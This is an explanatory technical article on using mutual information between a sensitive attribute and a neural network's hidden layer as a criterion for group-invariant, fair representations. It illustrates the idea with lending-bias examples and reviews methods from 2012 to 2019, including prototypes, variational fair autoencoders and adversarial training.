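# Mutual information between a sensitive attribute and a hidden layer as a criterion for group-invariant neural representations

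## What the criterion says and the terms it uses

In machine learning, a representation is the list of numbers a model computes from its input before producing an output. A representation is group-invariant when those numbers have the same distribution in every group of a population, for instance among women and among men. Neural network researchers often express this goal using mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure, in bits, of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Their criterion is that the activations of a chosen hidden layer have little or no mutual information with a sensitive attribute such as sex, ethnicity or age band. The criterion belongs to fair representation learning, which trains an encoder to keep useful information about a person while removing information about the sensitive attribute.

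### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Consumer lending shows what the criterion is for, because a file with no column for race can still contain a good deal of information about race. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a US online platform that approves and prices personal loans with no human intervention. To comply with fair lending law, the platform's underwriting model excludes race and gender. Lenders may not collect these characteristics either, so the platform had to estimate them for the audit. It inferred gender from first names. For race it used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines surname and place of residence to give a probability for each racial group. The US consumer finance regulator publishes code for the same estimate in its *proxy methodology*, including a version that uses geography alone.

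Specialists call the practice of leaving the attribute out and doing nothing else "fairness through unawareness". *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, describes it as generally insufficient, because features such as location can encode the missing attribute. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. Gillis trained a standard prediction algorithm on 2,000 applicants, using more than 40 variables for each but not race, and then scored 2,000 others. White applicants had lower predicted risks than minority applicants. Gillis simulated the defaults, so the size of the difference has no direct real-world meaning, but the exercise shows that a score can vary with race even when race is not an input.

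One feature may be enough to cause a legal dispute. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that the lender Earnest scored applicants partly on the average default rate at their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest agreed to drop the variable but denied all the allegations, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Earnest Operations reaches settlement with Massachusetts attorney general*.

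Dropping suspicious features one at a time does not generally stop a classifier from using group membership, because many features that each correlate only slightly with membership can together predict it well. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make this point in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in each of two equally large groups, and the group averages differ by 0.2. The best possible guess of the group from this feature is right 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of the same kind, it is right 84% of the time. A classifier that would have used the sensitive attribute can then reconstruct it from the other features, so deleting the attribute leaves the classifier's decisions almost unchanged.

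Deleting race and gender from the model's inputs also did not make the audited platform's prices neutral. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. Coots and colleagues attribute the differences to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they tested this explanation on a model they trained on the same features. The errors favoured Black borrowers and men, and including race and gender in the model would have corrected them.

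### The layer as a random variable

Fair representation learning leaves the features in place and changes what the network does with them. Let x be the features of one applicant. Each layer of an ordinary network multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a vector of learned offsets and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every resulting number:

φₖ(x) = σ(Aₖ φₖ₋₁(x) + bₖ), with φ₀(x) = x.

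Here k is the number of the layer, Aₖ and bₖ are its weights and offsets, and σ is the nonlinear function. The hidden layer is T = φₖ(X) for some chosen k, where X denotes the features of a person picked at random from the population. T is random because X is, even if the network is deterministic and always produces the same activations for the same applicant. The sensitive attribute S is also a random variable, the group to which that person belongs.

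Entropy measures the uncertainty about such a variable. For an attribute with a finite number of values,

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s),

where p(s) is the share of the population in group s. Two equally large groups give an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If one group makes up 90% of the population the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, since a guess is then usually right in advance. The conditional entropy H(S|T) is the uncertainty about S that remains, on average, for someone who has seen T. To obtain it, one computes the entropy of S among the people who share each value of T and averages the results, with each value of T counting in proportion to its frequency.

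Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(T;S) = H(S) − H(S|T).

It is symmetric, so H(T) − H(T|S) gives the same number whenever T also takes a finite number of values. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, use an equivalent form that makes the link with independence easier to see:

I(T;S) = Σ p(t,s) log₂ [ p(t,s) / (p(t) p(s)) ].

If T and S are independent, then p(t,s) = p(t) p(s) for every pair of values, so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. The converse also holds, because the sum measures how far the joint distribution is from the one that independence would produce, and it is positive whenever the two differ. Zero mutual information is therefore equivalent to group-invariance. I(T;S) cannot exceed H(S), because observing T cannot remove more uncertainty about S than there was to begin with.

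### The criterion and its side condition

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, write the criterion as

I(T;S) ≤ α, with α ≈ 0.

They describe α as a threshold below which the information counts as minimal, but give no general value for it. A fixed value would mean different things in different populations. With two equal groups, 0.05 bits is 5% of the total uncertainty about S, while with a 90/10 split it is about 11%. When the information is exactly zero, they state that the result is "unbiased decisions which do not rely on S". This is correct in one sense of "unbiased", which the proof below makes precise, but not in every sense used in the fairness literature.

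A layer that outputs the same numbers for everybody meets the criterion, since it carries zero bits about S, but it is useless. Cerrato and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, I(T;X) ≥ β for some positive β, so that the layer retains a minimum of information about the person's features. Such constraints are hard to impose on a neural network, so researchers commonly substitute a penalty for failing to reconstruct X from T. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024), a later review by some of the same researchers, puts the requirement on I(T;Y) instead, where Y is the true outcome, such as whether the borrower repaid. The choice depends on who will use the layer, since information about Y serves one prediction task, while information about X may serve purposes that nobody has yet specified. When repayment rates differ between groups, Y carries information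 about S, so keeping information about Y begins to conflict with removing information about S.

### One neuron by hand

The smallest possible layer is a single neuron, in this example a stochastic binary neuron, which outputs 1 ("fires") with a probability that depends on its input and outputs 0 otherwise. Cerrato and colleagues build a layer from such neurons because the information in each is easy to compute. In this example, groups A and B are equally large, and the neuron fires with an average probability of 0.6 for members of group A and 0.4 for members of group B.

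Over the whole population it fires with probability ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5. Write h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) for the binary entropy, the entropy of a variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Then

H(T) = h(0.5) = 1 bit,

H(T|S) = ½ h(0.6) + ½ h(0.4) = h(0.6) ≈ 0.971 bits,

I(T;S) = 1 − h(0.6) ≈ 0.029 bits.

The second line uses h(0.4) = h(0.6). The result would be 0 bits if the neuron were equally likely to fire for both groups, and 1 bit if it always fired for group A and never for group B.

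Even 0.029 bits can allow a substantial gap between groups. If a lender approved a loan whenever this neuron fired, it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Gupta and colleagues worked out in 2021 how large a gap a given number of bits allows. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies their result to every downstream classifier, meaning any decision rule that someone later builds on the layer.

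### What zero mutual information guarantees

When the information is exactly zero, no such calculation is necessary. Let D be a decision that depends on the person only through T. It may be a fixed rule, such as a threshold, or it may involve a random draw, as long as the draw has no connection with S. One can split the information that T and D jointly carry about S in two ways:

I(T,D;S) = I(T;S) + I(D;S|T) = I(D;S) + I(T;S|D).

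The terms with a vertical bar are conditional mutual information. I(D;S|T), for example, is the information that D carries about S among people with the same value of T, averaged over those values. It is zero here, since D contains nothing about the person beyond what is in T. The last term, I(T;S|D), cannot be negative. Therefore

I(D;S) ≤ I(T;S).

By the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from T alone can carry more information about S than T does. So if I(T;S) = 0, then I(D;S) = 0 and D is independent of S.

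The same conclusion follows without information theory. For a layer with finitely many values, the approval rate in group s is

P(D=1|S=s) = Σ P(D=1|T=t) P(T=t|S=s),

where the sum runs over the values t. The first factor does not involve s, because the decision uses only T. The second does not vary with s either, because T is independent of S. So the approval rate is the same in every group.

The guarantee covers decision rules that do not exist yet, so it is attractive when one organisation prepares the data and another uses it. Cerrato and colleagues describe a trusted regulator, with access to S, that computes the representation and passes it to a company that never sees S. Any decision rule the company then trains on T alone will be independent of S. The theorem does not apply if the company combines T with the applicant's postcode or uses a different threshold for each group. The result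 also holds only for a particular population. If the company starts serving another region, where features and group membership are related differently, the layer may no longer be invariant there.

### Demographic parity and separation

Equal rates of favourable decisions across groups are the fairness condition known as demographic parity, or statistical parity:

P(D=1|S=a) = P(D=1|S=b) for all groups a and b.

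The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of positive decisions. Zero mutual information between the sensitive attribute S and the hidden layer makes this gap zero, and the resulting decisions are unbiased in that sense. *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) also applies the term "perfect demographic parity" to a representation that is independent of S.

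Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan list three weaker versions of the condition in *Classification*: a maximum difference between the rates, a minimum ratio between them, and a maximum number of bits, I(D;S) ≤ ε. Some writers connect a minimum ratio of 0.8 with the "80 percent rule" in discussions of US discrimination law. The neuron above, with approval rates of 40% and 60%, has a ratio of 0.67 and fails that test, although it carries only 0.029 bits of information about S.

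Separation, also known as equalized odds, differs from demographic parity in that it takes the true outcome Y into account. It requires the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate in every group. In lending, this means that applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval whatever their group, and that applicants who would default also have equal chances across groups. In terms of information, the condition is I(D;S|Y) = 0 for a decision D and I(T;S|Y) = 0 for a layer T. *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) attempts to design representations under an equalized odds constraint.

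A decision can satisfy demographic parity and still violate separation as badly as possible. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, describe a hiring rule that accepts only the qualified candidates of a privileged group and the unqualified candidates of an unprivileged group. If half of each group is qualified, the rule accepts half of each group, so I(D;S) = 0. But among qualified candidates, it accepts only those from the privileged group, and I(D;S|Y) reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

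This rule would fail a requirement to keep information about Y, because it hires qualified candidates no more often overall than unqualified ones, but a less extreme rule could meet that requirement. Suppose an employer accepts 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified candidates in one group, and 60% and 40% in the other. The employer still accepts half of each group, and its decisions carry information about who is qualified, but the error rates remain unequal. Requiring zero mutual information between T and S does not exclude such a rule.

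### Two coins: information that no single neuron carries

A layer normally has many neurons, and I(T;S) refers to all of them jointly. Checking neurons one at a time can miss information about S that they carry together. In a standard example, a layer consists of two binary neurons, T₁ and T₂, that behave like independent fair coins, and S is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with S, even though the two together determine it completely.

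| T₁ | T₂ | S (do the coins differ?) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | ¼ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | ¼ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | ¼ |

If T₁ is 0, only the first two rows of the table are possible, and S is 0 in one and 1 in the other. S is split the same way when T₁ is 1, so knowing T₁ alone leaves a full bit of uncertainty about S, and I(T₁;S) = 0. By symmetry, I(T₂;S) = 0. The two coins together determine S, so I(T₁,T₂;S) is the full 1 bit.

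Synergy is information that several variables carry jointly but not individually. Griffith and Koch present the exclusive-or function, the case of the two coins, as its canonical example. The hiring rule above has the same structure, with the candidate's qualification and the employer's decision in place of the coins. Neither reveals the group alone, but together they do, because they agree for every member of the privileged group and disagree for every member of the other. Hamman and Dutta also give a more everyday example, in which the individual digits of a US ZIP code may carry no information about race although the complete code carries a lot.

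Adding up the information in separate neurons can also overstate the total. If S is one bit and two identical neurons each reveal it completely, their separate amounts add up to 2 bits, although together they carry only 1. Griffith and Koch call this redundancy. They show that redundancy can hide synergy (information available only from the neurons together), and vice versa. In one of their examples, S has four equally likely values, or 2 bits. Both neurons carry the first bit, and the second can be recovered only by comparing them. Each neuron then has 1 bit about S, so the sum is 2 bits. The joint total is also 2 bits, so comparing it with the sum does not reveal the synergy.

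Whether a layer carries information about the sensitive attribute can be determined only from the joint distribution of all its neurons, which quickly becomes unmanageable as neurons are added. Ten binary neurons have 1,024 possible patterns of activity, and a hundred have about 10³⁰, far more than the number of people in any dataset.

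## 2012 to 2017: from fair predictions to fair hidden layers

A yes-or-no prediction has only two possible values, so its mutual information with the sensitive attribute is much easier to estimate than that of a whole layer. Early work on fair classifiers accordingly put the penalty on the prediction. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added one to logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. Training minimises

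−Σᵢ ln M(yᵢ|xᵢ,sᵢ) + η R + (λ/2) ‖w‖².

M(d|x,s) is the probability the model gives to outcome d for a person with features x in group s. The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the true outcomes yᵢ, and the last keeps the weights w small. The middle term is the prejudice remover, and η sets its strength:

R = Σᵢ Σ_d M(d|xᵢ,sᵢ) ln [ P(d|sᵢ) / P(d) ].

The sums run over the people i in the training data and the two outcomes d. P(d|s) is the average of M(d|x,s) within group s, and P(d) is the average over everyone. R divided by the number of people is I(D;S) in nats, where D is a decision drawn at random using the model's probabilities. R is zero when the average predicted probability is the same in every group.

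Kamishima and colleagues tested the penalty on 16,281 records from Adult, a US census dataset. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the sensitive attribute is gender. The gap in the table is the share of men predicted to have a high income minus the corresponding share of women. The last column gives the mutual information between prediction and gender, divided by the geometric mean of their entropies.

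| Model | Accuracy | Gap | Normalised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, gender left out | 0.850 | 0.184 | 0.049 |
| η = 5 | 0.842 | 0.143 | 0.042 |
| η = 15 | 0.801 | 0.050 | 0.024 |
| η = 30 | 0.769 | 0.010 | 0.017 |

The penalty nearly closed the gap but lowered accuracy to 0.769. That is barely better than predicting a low income for everybody, since about 76% of the people in the data have low incomes. An older method, which adjusts a simple probabilistic classifier until the gap disappears, reached a gap of −0.002 with an accuracy of 0.813.

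R also constrains only the average probabilities. A lender that approves everyone above a fixed cut-off can still approve the groups at different rates if one group's probabilities are more spread out than the other's.

The larger limitation is that the penalty applies to only one prediction. A new model that uses the same features to predict something else still has access to all the information about S that they contain. Kamishima and colleagues called this remaining dependence between the features and S "latent prejudice". They illustrated it with a feature that is the sum of two independent quantities, one related to the outcome and the other to S, so the feature depends on S even though the outcome does not. They did not try to remove latent prejudice because few laws require its removal.

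Penalties on predictions are still in use. *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) extends the prejudice remover to several sensitive attributes at once, more than two outcome classes, and other definitions of fairness, including equalized odds. Like the original, it penalizes quantities computed from one model's predictions.

### One party cleans the data, others use it

*Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) moved the fairness requirement from the prediction to the data used to make it. An impartial party that may see S converts each person's features into a representation, and vendors build their classifiers on that representation alone. The idea came from an earlier proposal by Cynthia Dwork and others, which assumed someone could supply a measure of how similar any two people are and had no procedure for people outside the original dataset. Zemel and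 colleagues learned the conversion from data, so it also works for new people.

McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017), in *Provably Fair Representations*, described the roles in more detail. In their lending example, a credit bureau is the data producer, a bank is the data user, and a public regulator oversees how the bank uses the data. The bureau cleans the data and reports on its fairness to the regulator and its usefulness to the bank. The bureau does not need to know who repaid, which helps if that information is in the bank's own loan records. The separation matters because a bank that cares only about accuracy has little reason to look hard for unfairness. It might even test the data with a weak model so that the representation appears fair.

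*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) applies the same division to online advertising, where a data owner supplies a vendor who sells predictions to advertisers. Cerrato and colleagues reviewed the field's first ten years and concluded that this division of roles is the only advantage unique to fair representation learning. They consider other methods at least as suitable for making a single classifier fair.

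The producer cannot check the users' classifiers one by one, because nobody has chosen them yet. But if I(T;S) = 0, then by the data-processing inequality every classifier based only on T approves all groups at equal rates. No weaker condition guarantees this. To see why, suppose that every decision rule based on T approves all groups at equal rates. One such rule approves exactly those people whose layer takes the value t, so P(T=t|S=a) = P(T=t|S=b). The same argument works for every t, so T must be independent of S.

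McNamara and colleagues gave a version of the guarantee for layers that fall short of independence. With two groups, the demographic parity gap of any decision based on T is at most

1 − 2 × BER*.

BER* is the lowest balanced error rate (the average of the two groups' error rates) achievable when guessing S from T. For the single neuron of the previous section, which fires for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, the best guess is wrong 40% of the time in each group, so BER* is 0.4 and the gap is at most 0.2. A lender that approves a loan whenever the neuron fires reaches this maximum. If T is independent of S, no guess does better than a coin toss, so BER* is 0.5 and the gap is zero.

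The bound depends on the best possible guess of S, which McNamara and colleagues approximated with a small neural network. On both Adult and records of 7,214 criminal offences from Broward County, Florida, their estimates of the largest possible gap fell as they put more weight on fairness, while the error in predicting income or reoffending rose only slightly. If a better network could have guessed S more accurately, the true bound is higher than their estimate.

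Researchers developed three main ways of training a representation to be independent of S. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2019), Song, Kalluri and colleagues state that the fairness terms of all three achieve independence at their global optimum. This is true under different conditions for each method.

### Prototypes with equal shares from each group

Zemel and colleagues represented people by their closeness to K prototypes, which are artificial individuals v₁ to v_K whose features the algorithm learns. A person with features x belongs to prototype k with probability

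mₖ(x) = exp(−d(x,vₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x,vⱼ)),

where d is a distance that can weight features differently in each group. Closer prototypes get higher probabilities, and the K probabilities add up to 1. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = A_T L_T + A_X L_X + A_Y L_Y.

The fairness loss compares the average assignments in the two groups:

L_T = Σₖ | average of mₖ(x) in group a − average of mₖ(x) in group b |.

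L_X is the squared error from reconstructing each person as the average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities. L_Y penalises wrong predictions of the outcome. The prediction is also a weighted average, Σₖ mₖ(x) wₖ, where wₖ is prototype k's learned score between 0 and 1.

If training brings L_T to zero, both groups have the same overall chance of belonging to each prototype. If the producer then draws one prototype at random for each person, using that person's probabilities, and releases only the prototype's number, T is that number and I(T;S) = 0.

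The conclusion fails if the producer releases the whole vector of probabilities. Take two prototypes and two equally large groups. Everyone in group A has the probabilities (0.5, 0.5), while half of group B has (0.9, 0.1) and the other half has (0.1, 0.9). Both probabilities average 0.5 in each group, so L_T = 0 and a randomly drawn prototype has no mutual information with S. But the vector reveals each person's group, so its mutual information with S is the full 1 bit. A user who approves people with a first probability above 0.8 approves half of group B and nobody in group A. Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) raised the same objection in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, using an example in which one group's probabilities are always 0 or 1 and the other group's lie in between.

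On the Adult dataset, with gender as the sensitive attribute, Zemel and colleagues found that the two groups' chances of belonging to any prototype differed by at most 0.0027. They inferred that the mutual information with gender was very small. This holds for a drawn prototype, but their test of reuse used the full vectors. They trained the representation to predict income, then used it in a linear model to predict age. Compared with a linear model on the original features, accuracy was less than 7% lower and the gap between men and women was more than 97% smaller.

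Using a linear model for this test favoured the method, because the model's average output depends only on the average assignments, which training had already equalised. Louizos and colleagues later ran the method on Adult with 50 prototypes and tried to recover S with a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. The random forest detected information about S remaining in the representation.

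### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

Zemel and colleagues had hoped to replace the prototypes with layers of many continuous numbers, which can describe people in more detail. Two of them, Kevin Swersky and Richard Zemel, took part in doing so with Louizos. Their model is a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses the features into T and a decoder that reconstructs the features from T. For each person the encoder outputs the means and variances of a normal distribution, and T is a random draw from it. Training maximises, summed over people,

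E[ ln p(x|T,s) ] − KL( q(T|x,s) ‖ p(T) ).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the features well. In the second term, q(T|x,s) is the encoder's distribution for this person, and the prior p(T) is a standard normal distribution. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical.

Two features of the design discourage the encoder from storing S in T. The decoder receives S separately, so repeating S in T does not improve reconstruction. The prior is also the same for every group, so the second term pulls the distribution of T in each group towards the same prior.

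The prior guarantees that T is independent of S only if the KL term is zero for everybody, in which case T has the same distribution for every person and carries no information about S or anything else. In a useful layer, the distribution of T has to differ between people, so it may also differ between groups. Louizos and colleagues also trained the layer to predict the true outcome Y, because it could otherwise lose information needed for the task. When Y is correlated with S, this training can also add information about S to the layer.

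They therefore added a penalty that compares the groups directly, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity score between two points, k(t,t′) = exp(−γ‖t−t′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD = (average k within group a) + (average k within group b) − 2 × (average k between the groups).

If both groups are spread over the same regions in the same proportions, a person is on average as similar to members of the other group as to members of their own, and the terms cancel. In a simple example, T is a single number, always 0 in group a, and −1 or +1 with equal probability in group b. T averages 0 in both groups, so a penalty on the difference between the averages would be zero. With γ = 1, the three averages of k are 1, 0.51 and 0.37, and the MMD is about 0.77.

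With this similarity score and unlimited data, the MMD is zero if and only if the two distributions are identical, which is equivalent to I(T;S) = 0. For attributes with more than two values, Louizos and colleagues compared each group with the whole population and added up the results.

Their implementation only approximated the MMD. It used batches of 100 people and, in place of the similarity score, compared the averages of 500 randomly chosen cosine functions between groups. Two different distributions can have the same 500 averages, so this penalty can be zero even if T depends on S.

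As with the prototypes, the result depends on what the producer releases. The MMD compares the two groups' random draws. Suppose the encoder gives everyone in group A a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It gives each person in group B a normal distribution with variance ½, and the means vary across people according to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½. The draws have the same distribution in both groups, but a user who receives the means can identify nearly everyone's group. Louizos and colleagues used draws when making predictions and observed that the extra noise helped with invariance.

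Their clearest results come from the Extended Yale B dataset, which contains photographs of 38 people lit from five directions. S is the direction of the light and Y is the person's identity. They trained on 190 images and tested on 1,096. Logistic regression identified the light direction 96% of the time from the original images and 56.5% of the time from the new representation. Accuracy at identifying the person rose from 78% to 84.6%, because lighting is irrelevant to identity and interferes with recognition. The layer was still far from invariant, since random guessing among five directions would be right 20% of the time. A random forest identified the direction only 43.5% of the time, so the simpler classifier recovered more of the remaining information.

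### Adversaries that predict the group

The third method replaces a fixed formula for the difference between groups with a second neural network. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained this network, the adversary, to predict S from T, and trained the encoder to make the adversary's predictions as poor as possible. For two groups coded 0 and 1, let Adv(T) be the adversary's probability that S = 1. Its score is

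V = E[ S log₂ Adv(T) + (1−S) log₂ (1−Adv(T)) ].

The score is the average logarithm of the probability that the adversary gives to the person's true group. It is 0 for perfect predictions and negative otherwise. The full training problem is

min over encoder, decoder and predictor, max over adversary, of αC + βV + γE,

where C is the squared error in reconstructing X from T and E is the loss in predicting Y from T. The weights α, β and γ are set in advance. Without C and E, a useless constant layer would solve the problem.

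Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, worked out that, for a fixed encoder, the ideal adversary predicts the true conditional probability of S given T. Its average score is −H(S|T), which equals I(T;S) − H(S). Training cannot change H(S), which is a property of the population, so minimising V against an ideal adversary is the same as minimising I(T;S). V reaches its minimum of −H(S) exactly when the layer is group-invariant. The ideal adversary's score is −0.971 for the single neuron discussed earlier and −1 for an invariant layer with two equal groups.

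A real adversary may score worse than the ideal one, and its score then understates the information in the layer. Researchers later used this fact in designing training objectives. The two coins from the previous section are an extreme case, since the best logistic regression can do there is predict a probability of 0.5 for everyone. Its score is −1, the same as for an invariant layer, although the two neurons carry 1 bit. Training against this adversary would therefore not push an encoder to change them. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) notes in general terms that a strong adversary might recover what a weaker one missed during training.

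Edwards and Storkey also proved that if a classifier on T belongs to the adversary's class, its gap in decisions can be no larger than that of the best classifier in that class. This guarantee does not cover a bank that uses a more flexible model than the adversary. McNamara and colleagues had this limitation in mind when they objected that earlier methods showed only that one particular learner had failed to be unfair.

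Edwards and Storkey alternated between improving the adversary on one batch of data and the other networks on the next, because training the adversary to its optimum after every change to the encoder would take too long. They did not prove that this converges. The encoder receives only a weak signal about how to improve if the adversary is much too good, and an uninformative one if the adversary is poor. In tests on Adult and on US hospital records, with 100 random settings per method, their method combined accuracy with a low gap better than Zemel's prototypes did for most of the trade-offs they considered.

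Xie and colleagues dropped the reconstruction term and let the adversary distinguish any number of groups. With an ideal adversary and an ideal predictor of Y, their objective becomes

H(Y|T) − γ H(S|T) = γ I(T;S) − I(T;Y) + constant.

When Y and S are unrelated, as with faces and lighting, the encoder can remove all information about S and keep all information about Y. When they are related, the encoder cannot do both and γ sets the trade-off, so even a perfect adversary does not ensure that I(T;S) = 0.

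In their fairness experiments, Xie and colleagues set γ to 1, and at this value the objective does not require invariance. The chain rule for mutual information gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;S) + H(Y|S) for any layer T, so the variable part of the objective, I(T;S) − I(T;Y), can never fall below −H(Y|S). A layer that output the true outcome Y would reach this minimum, if the features allowed it, but it would carry all the information about S that Y does. Zemel's method and the Variational Fair Autoencoder also add a fairness penalty to other losses, so their total loss may be lowest where the penalty is not zero.

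Xie and colleagues reported the following accuracies on Adult and on German, a dataset of 1,000 people with good or bad credit ratings. The sensitive attribute was age in Adult and gender in German.

| Method | Adult | German |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | 0.823 | 0.723 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | 0.813 | 0.727 |
| Adversary (Xie and colleagues) | 0.844 | 0.744 |

To check for remaining information, they trained logistic regression to predict S from each representation. For all three methods, it was about as accurate as always guessing the larger group, so the higher accuracy on Y seemed to come without a loss of invariance. But logistic regression is a weaker test than the three-layer network used as the adversary in training, and it would miss a pattern like that of the two coins. Cerrato and colleagues later searched automatically for the best classifier and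 found that methods of this kind had serious difficulty removing sensitive information.

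## 2018 to 2019: mutual information as a training objective

The designers of the early methods chose a penalty that is zero when T is independent of S, and the link to I(T;S) came later. Two papers written in 2018 started from I(T;S) itself. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, added λ I(T;S) to the task loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Song and colleagues instead kept I(T;S) below a limit that the user chooses. Neither team could compute I(T;S) during training for a layer of continuous numbers, because this requires the overall distribution of T, which is a mixture of the distributions for everyone in the population. Both teams therefore trained on bounds, and whether a bound lies above or below the true value matters a great deal.

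### Lower and upper bounds

An adversary's cross-entropy is its score V from the previous section with the sign reversed. It equals H(S|T) for an ideal adversary and is higher by some excess G for any other:

cross-entropy = H(S|T) + G.

The excess G is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of S given T and the adversary's. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives

H(S) − cross-entropy = I(T;S) − G.

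The left side can be measured. Since G is never negative, the left side is a lower bound on I(T;S).

Suppose S has 1 bit of entropy and the adversary's cross-entropy is 0.98 bits. Then I(T;S) is at least 0.02 bits. The measurement gives no upper bound, so the layer could carry anything from 0.02 bits to the full 1 bit. Training the encoder against the adversary minimises this lower bound. Say the layer starts with 0.30 bits, of which the adversary recovers 0.25, and after training the adversary recovers only 0.02. Training may have removed nearly all the information, or it may have left all 0.30 bits in a form that this adversary cannot extract.

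An upper bound avoids this problem. If I(T;S) ≤ U and training brings U down to 0.02 bits, then I(T;S) is at most 0.02 bits. But if the bound is loose, reducing it may also remove information unrelated to S.

### A limit instead of a penalty

Song and colleagues stated the problem as

maximise I(X;T|S) subject to I(T;S) < ε.

I(X;T|S) is the information the layer carries about a person's features among people of the same group. Maximising I(X;T) would reward the encoder for storing any information in the features that reveals the group, and conditioning on S removes that reward. The limit ε is a hard constraint, so the encoder must lose useful information if keeping it would exceed the limit.

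To maximise a quantity one needs a lower bound, and a decoder supplies it. Let L be the decoder's reconstruction loss, the average of −ln p(X|T,S), where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the person's actual features when it sees both T and S. Then

I(X;T|S) = H(X|S) − H(X|T,S) ≥ H(X|S) − L.

H(X|S) is a property of the population that training cannot change, so minimising L raises the bound.

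For the constraint they offered two controls. The first, C₁, is the divergence term of the Variational Fair Autoencoder, the average of KL(q(T|X,S) ‖ p(T)) between a person's distribution of T and the prior. Their proof that it bounds I(T;S) comes down to splitting it into three parts:

C₁ = I(T;S) + I(X;T|S) + KL(q(T) ‖ p(T)).

Here q(T) is the distribution of the layer over the whole population. None of the three parts can be negative, so C₁ is at least I(T;S) whatever networks are used. But the second part is the useful information the method is meant to maximise. If C₁ is at most 0.05, the layer can hold at most 0.05 units of information about anything.

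The second control, C₂, avoids this by using an adversary:

C₂ = average of ln r(S|T) − ln p(S).

Here r(S|T) is the probability that the adversary assigns to a person's true group. When p(S) matches the true shares of the groups, C₂ is H(S) minus the adversary's cross-entropy, which is the lower bound described above. Song and colleagues derived it from an upper bound on I(T;S) that contains the true probabilities of S given T. Nobody can compute those probabilities, so they substituted the adversary's. Their corollary is that I(T;S) ≤ C₂ + ℓ if the adversary's probabilities are within a divergence ℓ of the true ones. In the example with a cross-entropy of 0.98 bits, C₂ is 0.02 and ℓ is unknown, so the corollary gives no numerical bound. They acknowledge that C₂ is certain to be an upper bound only with an optimal adversary.

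They recommended C₁ to users who want a true guarantee and C₂ to users who want a more informative layer. Gupta and colleagues, who proposed their own bound in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes* (2021), call one of the two bounds very loose and the adversarial guarantee unclear or "at best weaker".

### The earlier methods as one objective

Replacing the hard limits with penalties turns the problem into the minimisation of

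L + λ₁ C₁ + λ₂ C₂,

where the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ are fixed before training. Song and colleagues showed that earlier methods approximately fit this form. Zemel's prototypes, Edwards and Storkey's adversary and the method of *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* all have λ₁ = 0, and their λ₂ is the weight on the fairness loss divided by the weight on reconstruction. The Variational Fair Autoencoder has λ₁ = 1, and its λ₂ is the weight on the maximum mean discrepancy. The match is only approximate, because each method has its own version of C₂ and some also include a loss for predicting Y.

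The common form explains a weakness of the Variational Fair Autoencoder. With an ideal decoder, L equals H(X|S) − I(X;T|S). Adding C₁ with a multiplier of exactly 1 cancels the useful information:

L + C₁ = H(X|S) + I(T;S) + KL(q(T) ‖ p(T)).

The remaining expression does not depend on how much information the layer carries about individuals within the same group. Song and colleagues therefore note that this objective does not favor informative layers. In the supervised version, the loss for predicting Y has to favor them instead.

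Fixed multipliers also have no readable connection to a limit on unfairness. A user who wants C₂ below 0.1 has to train with one λ₂, look at the result and try again. Song and colleagues let the multipliers change during training instead:

max over λ ≥ 0, min over encoder and decoder, max over adversary, of L + λ₁(C₁ − ε₁) + λ₂(C₂ − ε₂).

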